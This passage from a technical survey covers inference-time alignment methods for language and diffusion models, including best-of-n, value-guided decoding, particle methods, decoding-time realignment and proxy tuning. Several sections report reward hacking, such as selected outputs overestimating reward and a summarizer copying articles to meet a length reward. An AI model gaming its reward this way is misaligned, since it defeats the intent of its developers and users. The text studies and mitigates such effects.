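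All these methods take a lot of compute per output. With a reward model the same size as the language model, best-of-16 takes about 32 times as many operations as generating a single response, because it generates and scores 16 responses.

### Tuning n to avoid reward hacking

Best-of-n is vulnerable to the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the more responses best-of-n compares, the more likely the selected response's score is an overestimate.

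Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n increases, the average true quality either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. The same holds for Best-of-Poisson and for the ideal π_β as 1/β increases. A search therefore can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses responses with both reward-model and true scores to solve for the point where more selection stops helping. For soft best-of-n, this is the zero-covariance condition described above.

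In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 60,000 responses to one prompt. The reward was correct except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower true quality. Even with only the top 5% affected, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

A more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The small reward models had 44 million parameters and were trained on preferences generated by a larger reward model, which also supplied the true scores. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Tuning n or β found the peak in true quality when quality rose and then fell. Where the small reward model was misleading throughout, the unmodified reference model was best. Because the true scores didn't come from people, the experiment doesn't show how well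 the tuned settings would satisfy human readers.

Softer selection helps less in some settings. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Soft selection added about 8 to 9 percentage points at good settings, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single selection strength was best for both safe completions and violations under every type of scoring error.

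Another remedy changes the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and lowers a response's score when the prediction is poor. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, but kept rising with this correction.

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n needs replacing. Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that it is suboptimal when the goal is a high average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the share of pairwise comparisons won is a better goal because people usually judge responses in pairs. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by that standard, and note that it also mostly beat Huang and colleagues' more complicated alternative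 in practice. They agree that too large an n leads to reward hacking, and propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Under either goal, a developer who uses plain best-of-n still has to tune n.

### Guiding a language model token by token

Best-of-n wastes most of its computation on complete responses that it then discards. A model that could tell early which beginnings lead to high rewards would avoid much of that waste. Adding up π_β over all the responses that share a beginning gives an exact rule for choosing the next token:

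π_β(token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) · E[exp(R/β)]

Here E is an average over the ways the reference model could finish the response after that token, and R is the reward of the finished response. Value-guided decoding trains a network to estimate the second factor without changing the reference model's weights.

Earlier methods of this kind, such as controlled decoding (CD), use the exponential of the average reward in place of the average of the exponential. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example where this fails. A safe token always leads to a reward of 0.1, while a risky token leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the correct factors are 2.7 for the safe token and about 1,100 for the risky one. CD assigns 2.7 and 1.6, so it wrongly favors the safe token.

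Q♯ learns the whole distribution of R, from which the correct factor can be computed for any β. The distribution depends on how the reference model finishes its responses, not on β, so one trained network can be used for a range of regularization strengths. For math problems, where an answer is right or wrong, the network only needs to output the probability of success, p, and the factor is 1 + p·(exp(1/β) − 1).

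To train the network, the guided model generates the beginning of a response, the reference model finishes it, and the network learns to predict the resulting reward. This trains the network on the kinds of text it will be used on. However, the guided model generates those beginnings at a single β, so predictions may be less accurate at values of β that lead to very different text.

Zhou and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter network, at β = 0.1, as a guide for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the drift from the reference model, in nats. MATH consists of high-school competition problems.

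| Model and test | Unguided | CD | Q♯ | Drift, CD | Drift, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is only slightly more accurate than CD, but it drifts much less from the reference model. The same small network also raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

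When Zhou and colleagues varied β on GSM8K, Q♯ had higher accuracy than CD at the same drift. CD's drift grew so quickly at small β that its accuracy fell below the unguided model's. These comparisons support using one value network for several strengths, but they don't show that it matches the accuracy of a model trained separately at each β.

The compute per output depends on the guide network's design. The more accurate version of Q♯ evaluates each candidate token separately. By the 2N rule, which counts two operations per parameter for each token, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 billion operations per token, and evaluating 20 candidates with a 1-billion-parameter guide would add 40 billion. Another version evaluates every token at once but scored about one percentage point lower in validation tests.

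### Particle methods for diffusion models

The same approach applies to image generators, with denoising steps in place of tokens. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-n and most other ways of steering a diffusion model during sampling approximate the same target, π_β. At each step, the ideal rule multiplies the reference model's probability by exp(v/β), where v is a look-ahead value for the partly denoised image. Computing v exactly is impractical, so many methods predict the clean image in one step and score the prediction. These predictions are poor early on, when the image is still mostly noise.

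Particle methods (sequential Monte Carlo) keep a set of partly denoised images, called particles, and repeatedly copy the promising ones and drop the others. They reweight in many small steps instead of one large one, which keeps the weights more even. Standard versions typically need thousands of particles, which is too many for image generation.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, reduce that number with a method called DAS. As Kim and colleagues outline it, each step of DAS does the following:

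1. Move every particle one denoising step, nudged in the direction that increases the predicted reward.
2. Predict the clean image from each particle and score it.
3. Compute how probable the move was under the reference model.
4. Combine the score and the probability into a weight, and resample the particles by weight.

The weight for a move from x_t to x_(t−1) is

[p(x_(t−1)|x_t) / m(x_(t−1)|x_t)] · exp( [c_(t−1)·r̂(x_(t−1)) − c_t·r̂(x_t)] / β )

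where p is the reference model's probability for the move, m is the probability under the nudged version, and r̂ is the score of the predicted clean image. The first factor corrects for the nudge. The factor c_t rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, so unreliable early scores have little influence. Kim and colleagues call this tempering. Multiplied over all the steps, the reward terms cancel except for the last, which leaves exp(r(x_0)/β), the weight that simple reweighting would use.

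On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS needed only four or eight particles to score high on both the target reward (an automatic rating of aesthetic quality) and ImageReward (a separate measure of human preference). Without tempering, even 32 particles gave low ImageReward scores. DAS matched or beat fine-tuned models, including Diffusion-DPO, on the target rewards and produced more varied images.

Another test limited each method to scoring 1,024 images. DAS reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 and an ImageReward of 1.25, while a method that fine-tunes the model reached 6.88 and −0.31. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to raise the aesthetic score at the expense of following the prompt.

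DAS needs a reward with a usable gradient, or a learned substitute for one. Kim and colleagues also recommend tuning β, which affects every step, so each new value requires generating new images. Particle methods therefore lose the main advantage of simple reweighting, which is that the same batch can be reused for all regularization strengths.

Goyal and colleagues measured how long reward-guided generation takes on Stable Diffusion 1.5. CoDe, which generates several candidates and keeps the best every few steps, took 22 times as long per image as ordinary sampling with 4 candidates and 180 times as long with 40. Their own method, UniCoDe, which adds reward gradients, took 29 to 41 times as long. It raised the aesthetic score by about 60%, compared with 19% for CoDe with 40 candidates, but drifted further from the reference model.

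This much extra compute is acceptable for choosing a strength. If steering takes 30 times the compute of ordinary sampling, testing six strengths on 500 prompts takes about 9 million forward passes, less than a third of one SDXL training run. The extra compute is much harder to justify for a public service, because each steered image would take about 2,900 extra passes. After roughly 10,700 images, the total would exceed the compute of the training run. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) avoids the extra compute per image by training the model on the results of such a search, but this requires a training run again.

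### Where trained models differ from the optimum

Reweighting and its step-by-step versions estimate how the ideal π_β would behave. A developer who uses them to choose β for a training run assumes that the trained model will behave similarly, which is not always true.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate one reason on a toy problem whose ideal distribution has several separate peaks. Reinforcement learning and direct training on the reward each found only some of the peaks, while DAS found all. Training minimizes KL(π‖π_β), which penalizes a model heavily for producing outputs that are unlikely under π_β but only mildly for omitting good ones. A network that can't match every peak therefore tends to cover only a few. Reweighted samples would overestimate the variety of such a model's outputs.

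Training can also fail to reach the optimum. Zhou and colleagues used a path-finding task in which a language model had learned a bad shortcut. It chose the first step at random from d options, so it succeeded one time in d. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, never beat that success rate, and DPO ended with an accuracy of zero. Q♯ solved nearly every case with the same reference model. A developer who used Q♯'s results to choose β for a DPO run would have expected near-perfect accuracy.

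Reweighting also requires a reward, which limits where it can be used. Rewards that check an answer against a known solution work on test problems, but they can't select among responses to a user's new question. DPO has no separate reward model, so a developer would have to train one, and its scores might differ from DPO's implicit reward. The developer could instead train one DPO model and use its log-probability ratio to the reference model as the reward. Methods that mix the two models' outputs are based on this ratio.

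## Mixing the outputs of two language models

An aligned model's log-probability ratio to its reference model can serve as the reward, so a developer who has trained one aligned model, the anchor, can calculate the optimum at any other regularization strength. The developer approximates other strengths by mixing the anchor's outputs with the reference model's. Any method of changing the effective strength after training is called realignment.

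### The geometric mixture

The formula for the reward in DPO, divided by β, is

r(y)/β = log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z

The optimum at another strength, β/λ, multiplies each reference probability by exp(λ·r(y)/β). Substituting the expression for r/β gives

π_(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ = π_ref(y)^(1−λ)·π_β(y)^λ

Z^λ drops out because it is the same for every response. The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still needs dividing by its sum.

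Liu and colleagues describe this result as a geometric mixture of the two models, with mixing weight λ. At λ = 0 the mixture is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the anchor. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, which approximates the effect of stronger regularization than the anchor was trained with, while values above 1 extrapolate past the anchor and approximate weaker regularization.

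In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose the anchor is the model at β = 1. Setting λ = 2 should then reproduce the model at β = 0.5. Squaring the anchor's probabilities and dividing by the reference model's gives 0.13, 0.48 and 1.18. Dividing these by their sum, 1.78, gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, which is the β = 0.5 row of the table. This calculation doesn't use the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

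For λ between 0 and 1, the mixture is also the distribution π with the lowest value of

λ·KL(π‖π_β) + (1−λ)·KL(π‖π_ref)

This is a special case of a theorem in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Interpolation is therefore a compromise between the two models. When λ exceeds 1, the second weight becomes negative, and the mixture moves past the anchor, away from the reference model.

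Extrapolation also magnifies the anchor's errors. If the anchor makes a response 10% too likely, the mixture's weight for that response is too high by a factor of 1.1^λ. The excess is 5% at λ = 0.5, 21% at λ = 2 and 159% at λ = 10.

This is a reason to train the anchor near the weakly regularized end of the range, so that most other strengths require only interpolation. But with very little regularization, the anchor can give some responses extremely small probabilities, and real training does little to make these accurate. In the example, response A has a probability of about 1 in 81 million at β = 0.1, and recovering its 28% share at β = 1 requires that probability to be roughly right.

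### What the identity assumes

The identity is exact only if training reached the optimum and the mixture uses the same reference model as the training penalty. That model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If a developer instead mixes the anchor with the original pretrained model, the mixture will scale the effects of supervised fine-tuning and alignment together.

*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) applies the same relation to image generators and calls convergence to the optimum an idealized assumption. It also notes that the link between the mixing weight and β requires the standard objective of average reward minus a KL penalty. A reinforcement learning run without that penalty has no β to divide by λ.

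The mixture still has a clear meaning when training ends before reaching the optimum. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Mixing therefore always gives the optimum for that reward at β/λ. But a model retrained at β/λ would learn from the original reward or preference data and might end up with a different implicit reward. So λ always adjusts how strongly the anchor's changes apply, but the mixture matches a retrained model only if both training runs come close to their optima.

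### Decoding-time realignment

Computing the exact mixture is impossible for a language model because the normalizing sum covers every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 responses of 100 tokens. In 2024, Liu and colleagues introduced decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which avoids the sum by applying the identity to one token at a time:

1. Give both models the prompt and the text so far.
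2. Read each model's logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum.
3. For every token, compute λ·h_aligned + (1−λ)·h_ref, where h stands for the logit.
4. Apply softmax to the combined logits and draw a token.
5. Append the token to the text and repeat until the response ends.

Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, because a logit is a log-probability plus a constant that softmax removes. A token with a logit of 1 in the reference model and 3 in the anchor gets a mixed logit of 2 at λ = 0.5 and 5 at λ = 2.

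Changing λ requires no training, so a developer can try dozens of values, or use different values for different users and prompts. However, both models have to run for every token. Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' weights, which leaves only one model to run but performed worse. A low λ also weakens the effect of the anchor's safety training, since it moves all of the model's behavior back toward the reference.

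### The error from working token by token

DeRa's step-by-step rule is an approximation. Suppose that every output has two tokens, each either A or B. The reference model gives the four outputs equal probability, and the anchor gives them 3/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 2/8. At λ = 2, the exact and token-by-token mixtures differ:

| Output | Reference | Anchor | Exact mixture | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
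| AA | 25% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 45% |
| AB | 25% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 5% |
| BA | 25% | 25% | 22.2% | 25% |
| BB | 25% | 25% | 22.2% | 25% |
| Starts with A | 50% | 50% | 55.6% | 50% |

Both models start with A half the time, so DeRa does too. The exact mixture starts with A more often because alignment training favored the output AA most. DeRa chooses the first token without information about what will follow it.

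The missing information is a single factor for each candidate token. For the exact rule, the token-by-token weight has to be multiplied by

F = E[ (π_β(rest)/π_ref(rest))^λ ]

where "rest" is the remainder of the response after that token, and the average is over the ways the reference model could finish it. After A, the factor is ½·1.5² + ½·0.5² = 1.25. After B, it is 1. The exact share of outputs that start with A is therefore 1.25/2.25, or 55.6%.

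When λ is above 1, F is at least 1, and it grows as the two models' continuations become more different. DeRa then gives too little weight to tokens that lead into text where alignment training changed the model a great deal. When λ is between 0 and 1, F is at most 1 and the error goes the other way. There is no error at λ = 0 or λ = 1. In the example, the error is small for interpolation and very large for strong extrapolation:

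| λ | Starts with A, exact | Starts with A, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 79.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 50% |

The same error arises when the reference model is uniform, in which case the geometric mixture is the anchor's distribution raised to the power λ and rescaled. Sampling from this power distribution can improve a model's reasoning. The token-by-token shortcut is low-temperature sampling, which makes each token choice less random. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two procedures give different results. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the correction factor and shows that the two agree on the last token, because no tokens come after it.

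The error can change which first token is more likely. Suppose the anchor gives AA 45%, AB 0%, and BA and BB 27.5% each. At λ = 2, the exact mixture starts with A 57% of the time, while the token-by-token version does so 40% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, gives a similar two-token example. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) concludes that matching the exact rule requires information about what follows each candidate token, so no adjustment to the current token's probabilities alone can fix the error.

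Chan and colleagues measured a related error in GPT-2. They multiplied its output probabilities under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is," to find completions that suit both. They scored 200 completions in two ways, by multiplying the probabilities of whole completions and by multiplying and rescaling probabilities token by token. Token-by-token scoring overweighted "a great guy" and underweighted "Carl Sagan" relative to whole-completion scoring. Generic openings such as "a" are likely under both prompts, even when the completions they lead to are not.

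As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a prompt that asked for a favorite physicist and author. The whole-completion scores correlated with these scores at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at 0.090. Because the two mixed prompts call for very different answers, this is probably a harder case than mixing an aligned model with its own reference.

A developer can correct DeRa's samples with the importance weighting described earlier. At each step, DeRa divides by a normalizer, the sum over the vocabulary of π_ref^(1−λ)·π_β^λ. The weight for a finished response is the product of these normalizers. In the first two-token example, the weight is 1.25 for AA and AB and 1 for BA and BB, which restores the exact mixture. Computing the weights takes almost no extra work, and their effective sample size gives an estimate of how far DeRa is from the exact mixture at a given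 λ.

The weights may become very uneven for long responses. Chan and colleagues instead apply sequential Monte Carlo, the particle method described earlier for images, to partly written responses. It converges to the exact mixture as the number of particles grows. In their tests, better approximations could also improve performance.

### The original tests of DeRa

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa with an artificial reward, so that they knew exactly what the models were being trained to do. They fine-tuned T5-small, a Google model with about 60 million parameters, to summarize news articles, then trained it with PPO at β = 0.1, using a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. Across the values of λ, DeRa earned rewards similar to those of models retrained at the corresponding strengths, and its summaries had a similar distribution of lengths.

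The test also reproduced reward hacking. A model can earn the full reward by copying the article and stopping after 45 tokens. A larger language model rated the summaries lower as the length reward rose, both for DeRa and for the retrained models, so a developer could have detected the problem with DeRa alone.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. The summarizer was T5-Large, which has about 770 million parameters, and the anchor again had β = 0.1. They applied DeRa at λ = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which approximates training at strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models at those strengths for comparison. Each model summarized 1,000 posts, and PaLM 2, a large Google model, chose the better summary in each pair.

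At some values of λ above 1, DeRa won more comparisons than the anchor did, which suggested that the anchor was too strongly regularized. The retrained models confirmed this, and their win rates generally agreed with DeRa's, even in extrapolation. In a second version with DPO, the win rates were again correlated, but DeRa's results indicated that the anchor needed more regularization.

DeRa matched the retrained models less closely on pairwise accuracy than on win rate. Pairwise accuracy is the share of human-labeled pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. DeRa and the retrained models had similar accuracy at small λ, but the gap widened as λ rose above 1. Pairwise accuracy depends on the probabilities a model assigns to fixed texts, whereas two models with quite different probabilities can have the same win rate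 if they generate equally good summaries.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the token-by-token approximation failing in extrapolation. Errors in the anchor would produce a similar pattern, because a higher λ magnifies them. Retrained models that had not reached their optima would also produce one, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. But agreement in win rates matters more for choosing a strength than agreement in probabilities, and the win rates agreed well on this small model.

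### Loss of coherence at high mixing weights

High values of λ can also damage the text. Liu and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding new claims. The model added claims at λ = 0.011, rewrote the arguments correctly at λ = 2, and copied them word for word with stray characters inserted at λ = 5. A chat model with 7 billion parameters ran words together at λ = 10.

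Rare tokens are a likely explanation. Suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of one in a million in the reference model and one in 100,000 in the anchor. Neither model is likely to produce it. But the anchor's probability is 10 times the reference model's, so the mixture multiplies the reference probability by 10^λ. If the other tokens' weights add up to about 1, the nonsensical token gets a weight of 0.0001 at λ = 2, 0.1 at λ = 5 and 10,000 at λ = 10. It would then appear about 9% of the time at λ = 5 and almost every time at λ = 10.

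*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) avoids this problem by filtering the vocabulary. At each step, the method keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the anchor's most likely token, then picks the one with the highest ratio of anchor to reference probability. An unfiltered mixture would approach the same rule if λ grew without limit, but it would choose from the whole vocabulary.

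This extreme extrapolation works surprisingly well with the filter. On the open OLMo-2 models, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the method's answers to the anchor's in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. Human raters preferred the method's answers in 58.7% of comparisons on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. These results suggest that the incoherence at high λ comes mostly from implausible tokens, and that the direction from reference to anchor remains useful well beyond the anchor. But the method gave mixed results on models trained with PPO, so this may hold only for DPO.

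### Later tests on larger models

Berdoz and colleagues also tested a simple mixture of the aligned and reference models, which appears to be DeRa with λ = 4. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on six preference datasets. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, a separate reward model rated the mixture's answers above the anchor's on average.

Human raters saw no such improvement. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one of the datasets, the mixture raised the average reward from 8.45 to 10.03. But in 502 human comparisons, it received an Elo rating of 1,513, against 1,524 for the anchor. An 11-point gap means the anchor would win about 51.6% of the time, and 502 comparisons are far too few to distinguish that from a tie. The extra reward at λ = 4 therefore brought no visible benefit to readers, as one would expect if the mixture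 had begun to exploit the reward model.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested DeRa at λ = 2 on four models, using DPO anchors. The Arena-Hard score is the percentage of comparisons a model wins against a fixed opponent, as judged by a language model. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and the table shows scores for the first turn of each conversation.

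| Model | Arena-Hard, anchor | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 | MT-Bench, anchor | MT-Bench, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 15.6 | 9.9 | 7.49 | 7.09 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 11.6 | 19.8 | 6.98 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.5 | 58.0 | 8.21 | 8.59 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26.2 | 36.3 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

DeRa improved both larger models on both tests. It made the smallest model worse and had mixed effects on the 3-billion-parameter model. On a third benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the larger models improved by 8 to 11 points. The two smaller models appear to do much worse there, but their DeRa scores are identical to two decimal places on both versions of the benchmark, which is probably a copying error.

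These gains show that λ = 2 can work better than the anchor's own setting, but they don't show that DeRa predicts the results of retraining. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, we can compare DeRa with retraining by using other results from Zhu and colleagues. The anchor had β = 0.01, so λ = 2 imitates β = 0.005. They also trained a model at β = 0.005 with the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, while testing DPO settings.

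| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Anchor, β = 0.01 | 25.2 | 45.5 |
| DeRa, λ = 2 | 36.5 | 58.0 |
| Retrained, β = 0.005 | 26.9 | 46.7 |

Halving β during training hardly changed the scores, while DeRa raised them by more than 11 points. This is probably because the DPO runs stopped well short of their optima. Two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps can end up about equally far from the reference model even if their values of β differ by a factor of two. DeRa doubles the anchor model's shift in logits from the reference model, regardless of what retraining would have produced.

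The pattern was different at a learning rate ten times higher, where halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 cut the Arena-Hard score from 31.0 to 9.7. As a forecast for β = 0.005, the DeRa score of 58.0 would have been wrong at either learning rate, and about 48 points too high at the higher one.

This comparison covers only one model, with one run per setting, and agreement was much closer in the T5 tests. But it indicates that how accurately DeRa predicts the results of training depends on the training setup, especially for DPO. Even where the prediction is wrong, the mixture may still be useful. A developer can use it directly or train a single model to reproduce it, as Zhu and colleagues and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) do in different ways.

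### Carrying a small model's alignment to a large one

DeRa still requires aligning a model of full size once. Two related methods avoid even that by training a small model and applying its shift in logits to a large one:

h_large + λ·(h_small,aligned − h_small,ref)

Mitchell and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues developed it as proxy tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024). Both used λ = 1 in their main experiments. If the large model is the same as the small reference model, the approach is equivalent to DeRa.

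Mixing outputs could greatly reduce training time, which grew about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest in the sweeps by Mahadik and colleagues. The large model needs no training, and its weights can stay private as long as its owner provides the logits.

The justification is again an implicit reward, defined by the log-probability ratio of the two small models. The formula approximates the large model's optimum under this reward. The justification further assumes that the small models' ratio is a good reward for text the large model writes.

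Mitchell and colleagues tested how much of the effect of alignment carries over between models of different sizes. They took base models of 65 to 180 billion parameters from the Llama and Falcon families and added the change that alignment had made to the outputs of 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 judged the answers to everyday requests and factual questions. On a scale where 0 is the small aligned model and 1 is the large aligned model, the combination scored nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy, with smaller gains in helpfulness. The reverse combination, a small base model with the change from aligning a large one, mainly improved helpfulness. Large models therefore seem to learn something during alignment that small models don't.

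Proxy tuning gave similar results. Liu, Han and colleagues combined the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the shift between the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's own chat version of it. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Test (score in %) | Small, tuned | Large, base | Large, proxy-tuned | Large, directly tuned |
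|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions, multiple choice) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K (math) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| CodexEval (programming) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

The programming row uses a small model tuned on code instead of the chat model. Proxy tuning nearly matched direct tuning at following instructions, but closed only about half the gap in math and a third in programming. In programming, the large proxy-tuned model was barely better than the small tuned model alone.

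Liu, Han and colleagues also varied λ from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, this time with free-form answers. Truthfulness kept rising with λ, but the share of informative answers peaked at λ = 0.4 and then fell, probably because the model declined to answer more often. A developer therefore still has to decide what to measure before looking for the best strength, as in an ordinary β sweep.

Mitchell and colleagues used the approach to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small model for each goal with DPO and mixed the two models' shifts in different proportions, which produced a smooth range of tradeoffs without a training run for each. Applying the mixed shifts to a 70-billion-parameter base model improved the whole range. Liu and colleagues derived the corresponding identity for any number of rewards, with a separate mixing weight for each aligned model.

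Later work extended the approach to reasoning and to models with different vocabularies. The formula normally requires a shared vocabulary because it adds logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) instead combines predictions for single bytes, and used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo models to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The combination beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

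*RAST* (2025) and *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) transfer the effects of reinforcement learning. In the second paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, from 14.6% to 17.5%. The gain is modest, but the small model was the weaker of the two, scoring 13.3% on its own.

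Choosing λ is harder here than in DeRa because a larger λ amplifies the small model's mistakes along with the alignment shift. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies the method to models that reason about images, tested values from 0.1 to 1.5. Values up to 1.0 noticeably improved on the large base model, but as λ approached 1.5, performance fell back toward that of the small tuned model. The best λ for a borrowed shift depends partly on how reliable the small model is, so dividing the small model's β by that λ would give a poor estimate of the best β for aligning the large model directly.

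## Mixing the denoising steps of two diffusion models

The geometric mixture π_ref^(1−λ)·π_β^λ gives the optimum at strength β/λ for both images and text. DeRa can approximate it for text because a language model computes a probability for every candidate token. Diffusion models don't compute equivalent probabilities. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, point out that for images a developer can compute neither the normalizing constant nor the reference model's probability for a given image.

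A diffusion model's noise prediction determines the Gaussian distribution for each denoising step. It also determines the score, the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of images at noise level t. A small change to the noisy image x_t in the direction of the score makes it more probable. The score equals the negative of the predicted noise divided by the noise's standard deviation.

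Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG) and Diffusion Blend mix the two models' scores, while DeRaDiff mixes their Gaussian steps. The three methods have different justifications but lead to the same calculation.

### Guidance with an aligned model

RLG adapts ordinary guidance, also called classifier-free guidance, which combines the network's outputs with and without the prompt as

(1−ω)·(output without prompt) + ω·(output with prompt)

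where ω is usually well above 1. Common values are 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 5 for SDXL and 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Image generators therefore extrapolate routinely, to make images follow the prompt more closely. RLG puts the reference model in place of the output without the prompt, and the aligned model in place of the output with it.

*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* justifies this with an implicit reward at each noise level, β·log(p_aligned,t/p_ref,t). The gradient of this reward is β times the difference between the two scores. Adding λ/β times the gradient to the reference score gives

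s_new = (1−λ)·s_ref + λ·s_aligned

The same rule works for flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. These models predict a velocity (the direction and speed at which the image should change) instead of the noise. The velocity is a fixed multiple of the image plus a fixed multiple of the score, so mixing velocities is equivalent to mixing scores.

The argument that mixing with weight λ approximates regularization strength β/λ is based on the end of sampling. As the noise approaches zero, p_ref,t and p_aligned,t approach the two models' distributions over finished images, so the mixed score approaches the score of the exact mixture. But the earlier steps largely determine the image's composition, and the argument doesn't prove that the mixed score is correct at those steps.

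### The control term in Diffusion Blend

Cheng and colleagues derive the exact score that the earlier steps need. For the optimum at strength β, it is

s_β(x_t) = s_ref(x_t) + ∇ log E[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t ]

The average is over the clean images x_0 that could have produced the noisy image x_t under the reference model. The second term, the control term, steers the sampler toward noisy images that are likely to lead to high rewards. It has the same role as the factor that Q♯ learns for each candidate token.

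Changing the strength to β/λ changes the exponent to λ·r/β. Because the logarithm is outside the average, the new control term is not λ times the old one. Cheng and colleagues therefore approximate the control term by ∇E[r(x_0)/β | x_t], which is proportional to 1/β. Multiplying this approximation by λ gives the approximate control term for β/λ, and the result is again the linear mix of the two scores. They call this method for changing the regularization strength DB-KLA.

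Controlled decoding also replaces an average exponential with an average reward, which led it to favor the wrong token in the earlier example. This substitution does less harm in DB-KLA because the anchor has already learned the exact control term for its own β. The errors cancel at λ = 1 and the control term is absent at λ = 0, so the substitution causes no error at either value.

Expanding the logarithm shows how the error grows between and beyond those points. To leading order, the mixed score lacks

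½·λ(λ−1)·∇Var[ r(x_0)/β | x_t ]

The factor multiplying the gradient is −0.125 at λ = 0.5, 1 at λ = 2 and 10 at λ = 5, so extrapolation is much riskier than interpolation. The variance measures how uncertain the final reward is, given the noisy image. If the variance is the same for all noisy images at a given noise level, its gradient is zero and the leading error disappears.

Cheng and colleagues prove a more general bound on the approximation error. The bound shrinks toward the end of sampling, when the noisy image nearly determines the finished one, and grows when β is very small. They warn that the method might fail if a developer greatly lowers the effective strength.

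### DeRaDiff's product of two Gaussians

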